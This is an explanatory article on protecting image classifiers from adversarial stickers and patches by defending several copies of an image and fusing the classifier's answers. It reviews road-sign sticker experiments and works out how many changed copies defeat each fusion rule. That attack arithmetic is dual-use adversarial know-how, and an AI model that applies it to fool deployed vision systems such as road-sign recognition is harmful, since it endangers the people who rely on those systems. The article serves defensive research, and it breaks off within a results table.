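# Combining Classification Decisions from Several Defended Copies of an Image

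## What does it mean to defend several copies of an image and combine the answers?

Fusing decisions over defended copies is a way to protect an image classifier against deliberately altered pictures. The system makes several copies of an incoming image, applies a defence to each copy separately, such as covering part of it, then runs the classifier on every copy and merges the results into one label. An alteration that survives in some copies may not survive in all. If the defence works on enough copies, the merged label is right even though the classifier would have mislabelled the original. How often this works depends heavily on the kind of alteration and on whether the attacker knew about the copies.

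### Classifiers and the attacks on them

An image classifier takes in the pixels of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Nearly all current ones are neural networks, and a network does not produce the label directly. Its last layer computes a raw score for each class, the logit, which can be any number, positive or negative. A standard formula called softmax then turns the logits into probabilities. If $z_i$ is the logit for class $i$, the probability is

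$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}},$$

so the values lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, and the label is the class with the largest. Suppose a road-sign classifier gives "stop" a logit of 5, "yield" 3 and "merge" 1. The probabilities come to 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Because of the exponential, a lead of two points in the logits becomes a ratio of more than seven to one in probability. A system that merges several outputs can work from the labels, the probabilities or the logits, and the choice turns out to make a difference.

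An adversarial example is an image altered so that a classifier mislabels it but a person still sees the same thing in it. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, classes this as an evasion attack, in which the attacker changes the input but not the trained model. To make the problem precise, researchers limit the size of the alteration. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) sets out the usual definition, in which an altered image $x'$ is an adversarial example of $x$ if the classifier mislabels $x'$ and the distance between the two images is at most some small $\epsilon$.

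One common limit lets the attacker change every pixel in the image, but none by more than $\epsilon$. A typical value of $\epsilon$ is 8/255, or eight steps on a brightness scale from 0 to 255. The result is a faint pattern over the whole picture.

Patch and sticker attacks work under the opposite restriction. The attacker changes a small area as strongly as they like and leaves the rest alone. Brown and colleagues were the first to demonstrate such a patch, according to *Efficient Certified Defenses Against Patch Attacks on Image Classifiers* (2021), and it made several networks output a wrong class with high confidence. An attacker can print a patch and attach it to the object, as *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) points out, so they need no access to the digital image at all. Eykholt and colleagues did something similar with plain black and white stickers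 on road signs. Zhao and Stamm (2021), in *Defenses Against Multi-Sticker Physical Domain Attacks on Classifiers*, describe both attacks with one equation. If $S$ is the original scene, $P$ the attacker's material and $M$ a map that equals 1 where the material sits and 0 elsewhere, the altered scene is

$$\alpha(S) = (1-M)\,S + M\,P.$$

The attacker changes pixels only where $M$ is not 0, so a defender who covers that area removes the attack completely. No mask can do this to a pattern that spreads over the whole image. Defences against spread-out patterns instead crop and rescale the image, compress it, or purify it with a generative model.

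Stickers can be hard to locate. Some patch defences look for the region that most influences the classifier's decision and erase it. Zhao and Stamm mapped those regions for a pedestrian-crossing sign and found that the stickers had moved the region completely off the sign, so erasing it would have left the stickers in place. On a speed-limit sign with stickers, the region covered nearly the whole sign, so erasing it would have left little to classify. A defender who cannot locate the stickers can still try many places.

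### From one image to one label

The defender starts with one incoming image $I$ and chooses $k$ masks, $R_1$ to $R_k$, each marking an area to treat. The defence $\psi$ may paint the area over, or fill it in from the surrounding pixels, which is called inpainting. Applying it to the original image once per mask gives $k$ defended copies,

$$\delta_\ell = \psi(I, R_\ell), \qquad \ell = 1, \dots, k.$$

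The same classifier, with the same weights, then runs on each copy and produces $k$ outputs. A fusion rule turns these into one label. Zhao and Stamm used two rules: majority vote, which picks the label predicted on the most copies, and softmax fusion, which adds up the class probabilities across all copies and picks the class with the largest total. The scheme is the same when the copies are made with crops or purification instead of masks.

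Zhao and Stamm call this arrangement a parallel defence. In a sequential defence the system applies the first mask to the image, the second mask to the result, and so on:

$$\delta = (\psi_k \circ \psi_{k-1} \circ \cdots \circ \psi_1)(I).$$

A sequential defence produces one heavily treated image, and the classifier runs on it once, so there are no decisions to fuse. If any mask covers a sticker, the sticker is gone from the final image, but so is whatever lay under the other masks. In a parallel defence, each copy is damaged only by its own mask, but it keeps any sticker that mask missed. The classifier must also run $k$ times. Neither arrangement is better in general. With inpainting, Zhao and Stamm got better results from the sequential defence when they derived the masks from knowledge of the attack, and from the parallel defence when they placed the masks at random.

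For example, a stop sign might have two stickers, one at the upper left and one at the lower right, which together make the classifier output "speed limit 45". The defender makes five copies and masks part of each. The mask on copy 1 covers the upper sticker, the mask on copy 3 covers the lower one, and a wider mask on copy 2 covers both. The masks on copies 4 and 5 cover only plain red paint, so these copies are compromised: they still contain the whole attack and are classified as "speed limit 45". Copy 2 contains none of the attack and is classified as "stop", provided that the wide mask leaves enough of the sign to recognise. Copies 1 and 3 each still show one sticker, so their labels depend on whether one sticker is enough to fool the classifier. If it takes both stickers, the vote is three to two for "stop". If either sticker is enough by itself, the vote is four to one for "speed limit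 45", and the defence fails even though copy 2 was classified correctly.

The second outcome is not unusual. *Minority Reports Defense* (2020) describes sliding a mask across the image so that a few positions hide the patch completely. Most of the predictions on an attacked image are expected to be wrong, so the defence detects the attack by looking for a cluster of neighbouring mask positions whose predictions agree. A majority vote over the same predictions would often return the attacker's label.

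### One edit reaches every copy

The attacker alters the original image, or the sign in the street before a camera photographs it, and so affects the defended copies only indirectly. If the attacker turns $I$ into $I'$, the copies become $\psi(I', R_1), \dots, \psi(I', R_k)$, which all depend on the same $I'$.

Even if a system defends each copy separately, the copies may not fail independently. Suppose an attack succeeds on any given copy 30% of the time. If the failures were independent, a majority of five copies would fail only about 16% of the time, and adding copies would lower that figure further. If whatever defeats one copy also defeats the others, all five fail together 30% of the time, and voting doesn't help. Real systems fall somewhere between these cases, and an attacker who knows about the copies will try to make them fail together.

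Defending several copies of an image differs from ensemble learning, which NIST defines as combining the predictions of multiple models. Those models have different weights and often different architectures, so an alteration designed to fool one may fail on another, although such alterations often carry over. Defended copies all go through a single model and share its weak points. *Enhancing Adversarial Robustness via Test Time Transformation Ensembling* (2021) combines predictions on crops and flips of one image, so it is a multiple-copy method despite its title. Results from ensembles of models provide some evidence about fusion rules, but they may overstate what a single model can gain from more copies.

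### What the attacker knows, and how to keep score

The weakest attacker does not know about the defence, so they alter the image to fool the undefended classifier, without designing the alteration to survive the defence. Carlini and colleagues call success against such an attacker "an absolute bare-minimum" and see no justification for studying this case by itself.

An attacker with query access can send images to the system and see either the label alone or the scores as well. They don't need to know that copies exist, because every answer they receive has already passed through the masks and the fusion rule. According to NIST, recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries, so having only query access is less of a handicap than it sounds.

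An adaptive attacker knows the defence, including its fusion rule, and designs the alteration around it. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines an adaptive attack as one constructed after the defence is fully specified and restricted only by the agreed limits on the alteration. Assuming this much knowledge is standard in security, where the rule that a system should stay safe even if its design is public dates to Kerckhoffs in 1883. The defender may still keep small secrets. For example, if the system draws new random masks for each image, Carlini and colleagues would let the attacker know how it draws them but not which ones it drew.

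The labels in the literature do not correspond exactly to these levels. NIST counts adaptive attacks as white-box, meaning that the attacker has full knowledge, and uses "gray-box" for anything between full knowledge and almost none. Zhao and Stamm use "blind" and "non-blind" to describe what the *defender* knows about the attack, and their attacker was always unaware of the defence.

Defences that stop attackers who are unaware of them often fail against attackers who know how they work. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), in *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, found that simple attacks with full knowledge of the defence easily broke most existing patch defences that clean up the image first. Researchers who test their own defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed to beat a specific defence, still tend to stop too early. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive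 Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, got round all thirteen of the published defences they examined, even though each had already been tested this way. Those defences are now dated, but NIST's 2025 text still calls for strong adaptive attacks in any evaluation.

Such an evaluation measures clean accuracy, the share of unaltered images that the system labels correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The two can differ widely. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (2026) reports a normally trained model that labelled 0 of 10,000 images correctly under a standard attack. Robust accuracy depends on the attack as well as the defence. A stronger attack can only lower it, so a high figure may mean that the defence is good or that the attack was weak.

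In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) compared 186 networks from a public catalogue, all trained on adversarial examples. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, the most robust of them reaches 93.6% clean accuracy and 75.28% robust accuracy under the 8/255 limit. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% clean accuracy. These are single networks that don't combine copies of an image, but masking can also lower clean accuracy, because a mask that would hide a sticker on an attacked sign hides lettering on an unattacked one.

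### Where the idea came from

Guo, Rana and colleagues drew wide attention to cleaning up images before classifying them with *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (2017), which appeared at a leading machine-learning conference in 2018. They tested five transformations on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes: cropping and rescaling, reducing the number of colour levels, JPEG compression, total variance minimisation (keeping a random subset of the pixels and rebuilding the simplest image that fits them) and quilting (rebuilding the image from small pieces of clean photographs).

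Guo and colleagues' cropping defence was already a parallel defence with fusion, though they did not use the term. It took 30 random crops of 90 by 90 pixels from an image of 224 by 224, enlarged each one, and averaged the classifier's predictions. Under attacks that made the undefended network fail on nearly every image, the network with this defence was correct on 40–60% of images, where the most one could expect was 76%. Total variance minimisation and quilting achieved 30–40%. The attacker in these tests knew the network but not the transformations, a setting they call gray-box.

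Guo and colleagues also combined different defences, giving half the weight to one quilted copy and splitting the other half among ten total-variance copies. In a further variant, the system took ten crops from the transformed images, so it applied two defences in sequence before combining the answers. They reported gains of 1–2% from combining defences and 2–3% from switching to a network other than the one the attacker had used. Against one of the four attacks, quilting alone scored 64.11% on the original network, quilting with the ten extra copies 63.99%, and all three defences together 65.31%. Quilting alone on a different network, Inception-v4, scored 68.14%, but that network was also more accurate on clean images, so the comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of switching. Even so, the extra copies added little in this test, although the attacker was not trying to defeat them.

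Athalye and colleagues then attacked these defences by taking the transformations and their randomness into account while altering the original image. This reduced accuracy under the strongest of the five defences to 0%, at the smallest alteration that Guo and colleagues had considered. They broke the defences one at a time and gave no figure for the weighted mixture, remarking only that combinations are usually not much stronger than their strongest part.

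All of this concerns networks from before 2018. By 2025, NIST considered adversarial training, formal verification and certified techniques such as randomised smoothing the most promising approaches. Its list did not include input transformations like Guo's, but randomised smoothing is related to the copy-and-fuse idea. It returns the prediction that is most likely when random noise is added to the input, and for some images it also provides a proof of robustness.

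Zhao and Stamm applied the idea to sticker attacks, which leave most of the image unchanged, so a copy can be entirely free of the attack. They also set out the scheme explicitly. One of its two branches uses "multiple defended images", and the final step offers a choice of fusion rules.

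## How do the fusion rules work, and how many changed copies defeat each one?

On copy $\ell$ of the $k$ defended copies, the classifier gives each class $c$ a logit $z_c^{(\ell)}$ and a probability $p_c^{(\ell)}$. Majority vote uses only the predicted label from each copy, while averaging rules use the scores. This difference matters under attack because an attacker can make the classifier very confident in a wrong answer, which a vote still counts only once.

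### The rules and their formulas

As a formula, majority vote is

$$\hat{y}_{\text{vote}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[\arg\max_j\, p_j^{(\ell)} = c\right].$$

The term $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if $c$ is the most probable class on copy $\ell$ and 0 otherwise, so the sum is the number of votes for $c$. Softmax fusion, the other rule that Zhao and Stamm used, puts the probability itself in place of the vote:

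$$\hat{y}_{\text{softmax}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} p_c^{(\ell)}.$$

Dividing by $k$ would turn the sum into an average without changing the winner. Logit averaging does the same with the logits:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{logit}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} z_c^{(\ell)}.$$

In *Voting based ensemble improves robustness of defensive models*, Devvrit, Cheng and colleagues (2020) compared this rule with majority vote for groups of separately trained networks. They noted that most earlier work on such groups had summed the logits.

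One can also multiply the probabilities:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{product}} = \arg\max_c \prod_{\ell=1}^{k} p_c^{(\ell)}.$$

Multiplying probabilities and averaging logits return the same label. The logarithm of the product is the sum of the $\log p_c^{(\ell)}$, and the softmax formula gives $\log p_c^{(\ell)} = z_c^{(\ell)} - \log \sum_j e^{z_j^{(\ell)}}$. The subtracted term is the same for every class on a given copy, so it cannot affect which class wins. The two rules can give different labels only through rounding, when a computer stores a tiny probability as exactly zero.

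Top-two voting comes from Meng, Su and colleagues (2020), in *ATHENA*. Their system transforms an image in many ways, for example by rotating, shifting or compressing it, and classifies each version with a network trained for that transformation. It is therefore partly a parallel defence and partly an ensemble of models. In top-two voting, each version contributes a vote for its most probable class and another for the runner-up:

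$$\hat{y}_{\text{top-2}} = \arg\max_c \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\left[c \text{ is among the two largest } p_j^{(\ell)}\right].$$

Meng and colleagues noticed that some of their networks classified attacked images with low confidence, in which case the correct class might rank second. The rule's weakness is that it gives a class as much credit for ranking second as for ranking first. If "stop" ranks first and "yield" second on every copy, the two classes tie even without an attack. This could easily happen with defended copies of one image, since the same lookalike class tends to rank second on most of them.

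Finally, a consensus threshold lets the system refuse to answer. If $n_c$ is the number of votes for class $c$, the system returns the most common label only if its count reaches a threshold $T$:

$$\hat{y}_{\text{consensus}} = \begin{cases} \arg\max_c n_c & \text{if } \max_c n_c \ge T, \\ \text{reject} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Votes are whole numbers, so ties are common when there are few copies. An odd number of copies prevents ties only if just two classes receive votes, because five copies can still split 2–2–1. Devvrit and colleagues break ties arbitrarily. Common numerical software returns whichever tied class the programmer listed first. A designer could instead reject the image or settle the tie using the summed probabilities, which almost never tie exactly. A consensus threshold above half of the copies rules out ties among accepted labels, because two classes cannot both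 have more than half of the votes.

### Two cases in which the rules disagree

In this example, a road-sign classifier has three classes, in the order stop, yield and speed limit. It classifies five defended copies of an image whose true class is stop.

In case A, three copies give stop, yield and speed limit the probabilities (.55, .35, .10), (.50, .40, .10) and (.52, .38, .10). The other two both give (.01, .01, .98). One would expect roughly these values if masks had hidden the stickers and part of the sign on three copies but left the stickers intact on two. Stop wins the vote by 3 to 2. The probabilities add up to 1.59 for stop, 1.15 for yield and 2.26 for speed limit, so softmax fusion returns the wrong label. The two compromised copies contribute 1.96 of the 2.26.

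Softmax fusion fails here because the classifier assigns such a high probability to speed limit on those two copies. Suppose it assigned speed limit a probability $q$ on each copy and split the remainder evenly between the other classes. Stop would then total $2.57 - q$ and speed limit $0.30 + 2q$, so speed limit would win only if $q$ were above about 0.76, and an attack that raised $q$ to only 0.70 would fail.

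In case B, the classifier is narrowly wrong on three copies, which give (.45, .05, .50), and confidently right on the other two, which give (.90, .05, .05). Speed limit wins the vote by 3 to 2, but stop wins under softmax fusion by 3.15 to 1.60.

| Rule | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | stop, 3 to 2 | speed limit, 3 to 2 |
| Softmax fusion | speed limit, 2.26 to 1.59 | stop, 3.15 to 1.60 |
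| Product, or logit averaging | speed limit, about 67 to 1 | stop, about 236 to 1 |
| Top-two voting | stop or yield, depending on ties | stop, or a tie with speed limit |
| Consensus of at least 4 in 5 | reject | reject |

The ratios in the third row compare the products for the two leading classes. Multiplication picks the same class as softmax fusion in both cases, but by a far larger margin. In top-two voting, stop and yield tie for second place at .01 in the two extreme copies in case A. Each has three votes from the other copies, so the result depends on how the extreme copies' second votes are assigned.

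### What the older theory assumed

Engineers combined classifier outputs long before adversarial examples became a concern. *On Combining Classifiers* (Kittler, Hatef and colleagues, 1998) derives the product, sum and vote rules from one starting point by adding assumptions.

They begin with several classifiers, each of which measures a different property of the same object. Let $x_\ell$ be the measurement that classifier $\ell$ uses and $P(c)$ the probability of class $c$ before any measurement. The ideal decision picks the class that is most probable given all the measurements together. If the measurements are statistically independent within each class, Bayes' theorem reduces this to picking the class with the largest

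$$P(c)^{-(k-1)} \prod_{\ell=1}^{k} P(c \mid x_\ell).$$

When all classes are equally likely beforehand, this is the product rule. To get to the sum, Kittler and colleagues assume in addition that no single measurement shifts the probabilities much. They write $P(c \mid x_\ell) = P(c)\,(1 + \delta_{c\ell})$ with small $\delta_{c\ell}$, multiply out, and drop every term that contains two or more of the small quantities. What remains is

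$$P(c)\Big(1 + \sum_{\ell=1}^{k} \delta_{c\ell}\Big),$$

and with equally likely classes the largest of these belongs to the class with the largest sum of probabilities. Majority vote then follows from the sum by rounding: set the top class on each classifier to 1 and all the others to 0.

The sum rule therefore rests on stronger assumptions than the product rule, including one that Kittler and colleagues call unrealistic in most applications. Yet it did better in their tests. They combined four classifiers on 2,213 handwritten digits from American envelopes. Individually, the classifiers were right on 90.85% to 94.77% of the digits. The sum rule reached 98.05% and majority vote 97.96%, a difference of two digits. The median of the probabilities, which ignores outliers, reached 98.19%. The product rule reached only 84.69%, worse than any individual classifier. A second test checked the identity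 of 37 people from a frontal photograph, a profile and a voice recording. The sum rule had an error rate of 0.7%, and the product rule had 1.4%, no better than the voice recording alone.

The product rule did badly because a single classifier that gives the true class a probability of zero makes the whole product zero, whatever the other classifiers returned. In the digit test, the best single classifier often gave the true digit a probability of 0.00 when another classifier identified it with certainty.

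Kittler and colleagues also worked out how errors in the estimated probabilities carry through. If classifier $\ell$ is off by $e_\ell$ on a class whose correct probability is $P_\ell$, the errors change the product and the sum by approximately the factors

$$1 + \sum_\ell \frac{e_\ell}{P_\ell} \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + \frac{\sum_\ell e_\ell}{\sum_\ell P_\ell}.$$

The product rule divides each classifier's error by that classifier's probability, which may be tiny. Suppose the correct probabilities for two classifiers are .90 and .02, and each estimate is .01 too high. The product is then about 51% too high, almost entirely because of the second classifier, while the sum is about 2% too high.

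The product rule did better in other tests from the period. van Breukelen, Duin and colleagues (1998), in *Handwritten digit recognition by combined classifiers*, got their best results from the mean, the median and the product, and the product was best for linear classifiers. Alexandre, Campilho and Kamel (2001), in *On combining classifiers using sum and product rules*, proved the sum and product rules equivalent in a special case with two classes. If there are two classes and two classifiers, which give the first class probabilities $p$ and $q$, the product rule chooses that class when $pq > (1-p)(1-q)$. This simplifies to $p + q > 1$, which is also the sum rule's condition. The product rule can therefore work well, but it is fragile when some outputs are close to zero, and an attack on an image classifier can produce such outputs.

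The theory applies only partly to defended copies. The independence assumption fits worst, because the copies share one image and one network. Kittler and colleagues distinguish their setting from one where all the classifiers use the same representation and so estimate the same quantity. Defended copies are closer to the second setting. The error analysis also assumes small errors that no one controls, whereas an attacker produces large errors, all towards the same wrong class.

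### How many copies must an attack change?

Here, a copy counts as changed only if the attack changes the classifier's output on it. Many more copies can contain altered pixels.

Suppose the true class leads its strongest rival by $M$ votes in a majority vote. Moving one vote from the true class to the rival cuts the margin by 2, so after $m$ moved votes the margin is $M - 2m$, and the rival wins once $2m > M$. If eleven copies split 9 to 2, then $M = 7$. Three moved votes leave the true class ahead by 6 to 5, and a fourth puts the rival ahead by 6 to 5. If twelve copies split 10 to 2, four moved votes produce a 6–6 tie and a fifth makes the rival win. It is safer to count a tie as a defeat, since the attacker may know how the system breaks ties.

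An attack that makes the classifier wrong in a different way on each copy is much less efficient, because moving a vote from the true class to a third class cuts the margin by only 1. When the vote is 9 to 2, the attacker must remove eight votes instead of four, provided that the stray votes all go to different classes. If the vote starts out unanimous, an attacker who steers every changed vote to the same rival needs just over half of the copies. Any copy that the classifier gets wrong without an attack lowers that number, and it counts double if the wrong label is the rival's.

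Meng and colleagues measured this for a vote among 22 networks on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes. Their attacker knew the whole system and worked through the networks one at a time. When the change to an image was limited to 5% of the image's magnitude, the attack fooled about one network on average, and the vote was wrong on 7.4% of the attacked images. With a limit of 27.5%, it fooled 18 on average, and the vote was wrong on 71.8%. The stronger changes were plainly visible. The networks date from 2020, but votes are still counted the same way.

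Softmax fusion needs a different count because the copies do not all weigh the same. Let $u$ be the average lead, in probability, of the true class over the rival on the unchanged copies. In the worst case, the classifier gives the rival a probability of 1 on every changed copy, so each of these contributes $-1$ to the total lead. If a share $f$ of the copies is changed, the average lead over all of them is

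$$(1-f)\,u - f,$$

which is negative once

$$f > \frac{u}{1+u}.$$

If the classifier is unsure on the unchanged copies, with $u = 0.2$, softmax fusion fails once more than one sixth of the copies are changed. Out of twelve copies, three changed ones are enough to defeat it, and two produce a tie. With $u = 0.5$, the limit is one third. The limit approaches one half as $u$ approaches 1, but stays below it.

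In case A, stop leads speed limit by an average of 0.42 on the three good copies, which gives a limit of about 30%. Two of the five copies are changed, or 40%, so the rule fails. With only one changed copy alongside the three good ones, the share would be 25% and stop would win by 1.58 to 1.28. But the attacker may choose a different rival. Stop leads yield by an average of only 0.15 on the same three copies, so an attack aimed at yield would succeed with about 13% of the copies changed. An attacker who can also choose which copies to change should start with those on which the classifier is most confident, since that lowers $u$ for the rest.

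The same formula works for majority vote if $u$ is replaced with $v$, the average lead in *votes* on the unchanged copies, where a vote for the true class counts as 1, a vote for the rival as $-1$ and any other vote as 0. In the worst case, majority vote fails once the share of changed copies exceeds $v/(1+v)$, so it tolerates more changed copies than softmax fusion whenever $v$ is larger than $u$. This happens when the classifier is right on the unchanged copies but with low confidence. If it is right on all of them, $v$ is 1 and the limit is one half, even if $u$ is only 0.2. Softmax fusion tolerates more changed copies when the classifier is narrowly wrong on some unchanged copies and confidently right on others.

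Logit averaging has no such limit, because logits are unbounded. Suppose that on nine copies the true class leads its rival by 2 in logits, and on the tenth it trails by 20. The total is $18 - 20 = -2$, so the single copy decides the label. If these are the only two classes, a lead of 2 in logits becomes a lead of 0.76 in probability, so the nine copies contribute 6.85 to softmax fusion and the tenth subtracts only 1. An attacker would need seven such copies to overturn the nine. In practice a network's logits are finite, and the limits on the alteration restrict how far an attacker can push them. But the designer of the fusion rule doesn't know the largest possible shift in advance, whereas the bound on a probability holds for any network. Multiplying probabilities has the same weakness, since it gives the same label as averaging logits.

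Devvrit and colleagues saw this when they summed the logits of three adversarially trained networks and attacked the sum. On the attacked images, two of the networks were right 65.5% and 66.8% of the time, the third 48.8%, and the sum 51.9%. The third network's logits pulled the sum towards the wrong class on images that the other two mostly classified correctly. These networks had different output scales. Defended copies that share a network may be more evenly matched on clean images, but summing their logits doesn't ensure that they stay that way under attack.

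### Refusing to answer

With a consensus threshold, an attacker can try to get a wrong label accepted or get the image rejected, and the two require very different numbers of changed copies. In *Consensus Adversarial Defense Method Based on Augmented Examples*, Ding, Cheng and colleagues make 64 copies of an image by swapping brightness levels within its red, green and blue components, with four variants of each. They also train the network on such copies. On CIFAR-10, they accept a label only if at least 60 of the 64 copies agree on it. An attacker must therefore produce the same wrong label on 60 copies to get it accepted, but can force a rejection by changing five copies if all 64 originally agreed. In general, with a threshold of $T$, forcing a wrong answer takes $T$ copies with the same wrong label, and forcing a rejection takes $n - T + 1$ changed copies, where $n$ is the number that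 vote for the true class. Raising the threshold makes it harder to force a wrong answer but easier to force a rejection.

Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on what happens after the system rejects an image. Rejection does little harm if a person then checks the image, but a car approaching a stop sign still has to act without a classification.

Ding and colleagues count a rejected attack as a success for the defense, which makes their success rates hard to compare with robust accuracy. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, they report a success rate of 99.3% against one attack, but the system labeled only 2.3% of those images correctly and rejected nearly all the others. Averaged over their three datasets and all the attacks with full access to the network, the success rate was 80.3% and the share of correct labels was 48.3%.

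The threshold also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. With one network, ResNet-50, accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images was 91.3% after the retraining but fell to 82.6% once the system required consensus, because it rejected images that it would otherwise have classified correctly. Ding and colleagues chose 60 because it gave the best combined score on clean and attacked images, 80.0%. A threshold of 32 gave 77.2%, and unanimity gave 78.7%.

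Ding and colleagues' weakest and most informative result was with VGG-16, an older network design. Under PGD, a standard iterative attack, the system labelled 10.8% of images correctly and had a success rate of 23.8%. On the remaining 76.2%, it accepted a wrong label, which requires at least 60 of the 64 copies to agree, even though the attack was not designed to meet this threshold. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that their defence fails if the attack succeeds on all the copies. All these networks are from before 2025.

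*Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles* (Jonas and Evans, 2020) defines three ways to combine separate models, the first two of which allow rejection. Under *unanimity*, the system returns a label only if all models agree on it. Under *majority*, more than half must agree, which is stricter than the majority vote defined earlier, where the largest group wins even with less than half. Under *averaging*, the system averages the models' scores and always answers. Because a rejection counts as safe, an attack defeats unanimity only if it makes every model return the same wrong class.

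They also prove that if no permitted alteration can make the averaged scores favour a wrong class, then none can make the models unanimously wrong. This is because if every model scored the same wrong class above the true one, the average would too. This guarantee does not extend to voting. In case B, the averaged scores favour stop, but three of the five copies are classified as speed limit.

Jonas and Evans tested the rules on MNIST with small networks, each trained to resist attacks on only some of the digits, against alterations of up to a tenth of the brightness range per pixel. A single network trained on all digits had a certified accuracy of 72.7% and mislabelled 5.0% of clean images. With ten specialised networks and unanimity, certified accuracy rose to 85.4% and clean errors fell to 0.1%, but the system rejected 9.7% of clean images. Averaging the ten gave a certified accuracy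 of 85.6%, with 1.5% clean errors and no rejections. These gains came from combining networks that were deliberately trained to differ. Jonas and Evans could certify almost nothing for the majority rule with five networks when they checked each network separately, because only one of the five was trained to protect any given digit and a majority needs three.

### Capped influence against confidence

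Majority vote limits each copy to one vote but discards the classifier's confidence. The limit is useful when an attack leaves a minority of copies badly wrong. In case A, the classifier is hesitant on the good copies, perhaps because the masks cover part of the sign, and very sure on the bad ones, so confidence is a poor guide to which copies to trust. Devvrit and colleagues favour voting for this reason, citing the common observation that networks give wrong answers on adversarial examples with high confidence.

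Confidence is useful when the defence weakens the attack on most copies without removing it. The classifier may then be slightly wrong on many copies and clearly right on the few where the defence worked best, as in case B, and softmax fusion lets those few outweigh the rest. The uncertain outputs that led Meng and colleagues to top-two voting are consistent with this. They are also compatible with the observation about high confidence, which concerns attacked images before any transformation, because Meng and colleagues looked at images after a transformation had disturbed the attack.

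An adaptive attacker can choose which of these situations the defender faces. To defeat a vote, the attacker only needs to push just over half of the copies slightly past the point where the label changes, and pushing those copies further doesn't help. Against softmax fusion, the attacker can focus on fewer copies and make the classifier as confident as possible in the wrong label for each. Outputs that defeat one rule may therefore not defeat the other.

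## What did the test on stickered road signs find?

Zhao and Stamm tested both of their fusion rules on photographs of real road signs with physical stickers on them. The experiment is dated, because the classifier is from 2017 and very small by current standards. It is still useful because it compares majority vote with softmax fusion, and parallel with sequential defence, on the same attacked objects.

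### The signs and the stickers

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) presented both the classifier and the attack in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. Their network, LISA-CNN, has three convolutional layers and one fully connected layer. They trained it on the 17 most common signs in LISA, a collection of US traffic-sign images, and it labelled 91% of the test images correctly. It classified a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "speed limit 45" from all 15 camera positions in a lab test and in 84.8% of the frames filmed from a moving car.

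Zhao and Stamm bought six signs: pedestrian crossing, stop, yield, signal ahead, speed limit 25 and speed limit 45. They put stickers on each sign in 15 arrangements, each designed to produce a different wrong label, and photographed every arrangement from the front. The classifier mislabelled all 90 photographs and gave 86 of them the label the stickers were designed to produce. It made no errors on the same signs without stickers.

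The test used photographs of signs with real stickers. Adding the stickers digitally would have been much less work, but the researchers had found that defences behave very differently on simulated stickers, which lack the blur, sensor noise and curved surfaces of a real photograph.

### Masks and treatments

The defender first needs masks, and their quality depends on what the defender knows. In the easiest test, the defender knew that the sign was under attack and where the stickers were supposed to be. This test used one mask and one defended image, so there was nothing to fuse, but it shows how well each treatment works when applied to the right area.

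Painting the masked area white corrected 43.39% of the attacked photographs, and painting it black corrected 45.56%. Each colour leaves about half of the stickers unchanged, since painting a white sticker white has no effect. Threshold recolouring, which turns bright pixels black and dark pixels white, changes both kinds of sticker and corrected 92.22%. Inpainting corrected 67.78%. Zhao and Stamm attribute its lower score mainly to slight misalignment between the digital masks and the stickers on the actual signs. They do not name the inpainting algorithm, which makes the result hard to reproduce.

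In the second test, the defender knew the attack method but not whether a given sign had stickers or where they were. The defender assumed that the classifier's label for the image was the one the attacker wanted. For each sign that might really be in the picture, the defender worked out where the attack would have placed stickers to produce that label, and used those places as an estimated mask. This gave six masks per image, one for each sign that Zhao and Stamm had bought. The defender did the same for signs without stickers, where the masks could do harm.

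In the third test, the defender knew nothing about the attack and used random masks made of small square windows. The windows either fell anywhere and could overlap, or filled randomly chosen blocks of a regular grid.

### Three measures

The *defence rate* (DR) is the share of misclassified attacked images that the defence corrects. Because the stickers fooled the classifier every time, it equals robust accuracy here. The *classification drop* (CD) is the accuracy that the defence costs on images without stickers. *Post-defence accuracy* (PDA) combines the two. If a share $\pi$ of all images is under attack and the classifier's clean accuracy is CA, then

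$$\text{PDA} = (1-\pi)(\text{CA} - \text{CD}) + \pi\,\text{DR}.$$

Zhao and Stamm set $\pi$ to one half, and CA was 1, so PDA is the average of $1-\text{CD}$ and DR. With no defence, every clean image is classified correctly and every attacked image incorrectly, so PDA is 50%. A defence that scores below 50% therefore performs worse than no defence.

Few road signs carry adversarial stickers, so setting $\pi$ to one half overstates the value of defences that damage clean images. A defence is better than no defence only if $\pi\,\text{DR}$ is larger than $(1-\pi)\,\text{CD}$. For threshold recolouring with six estimated masks, this requires stickers on more than 39% of signs under majority vote and more than 21% under softmax fusion. For inpainting with 100 random grid masks and softmax fusion, stickers on 0.4% of signs are enough.

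### Majority vote against softmax fusion

Zhao and Stamm reported twelve pairs of results in which only the fusion rule differs. Each cell below gives the percentage for majority vote first and softmax fusion second.

| Masks | Treatment | Defence rate | Classification drop | PDA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 estimated | white | 39.89 / 41.86 | 33.33 / 16.67 | 53.28 / 62.60 |
| 6 estimated | black | 7.94 / 6.90 | 16.67 / 0 | 45.63 / 53.48 |
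| 6 estimated | threshold | 51.74 / 64.53 | 33.33 / 16.67 | 59.21 / 73.93 |
| 6 estimated | inpainting | 35.60 / 35.14 | 0 / 0 | 67.80 / 67.57 |
| 6 random, overlapping | threshold | 12.10 / 12.71 | 23.67 / 16.50 | 44.22 / 48.11 |
| 6 random, grid | threshold | 12.36 / 12.55 | 12.83 / 12.67 | 49.76 / 49.94 |
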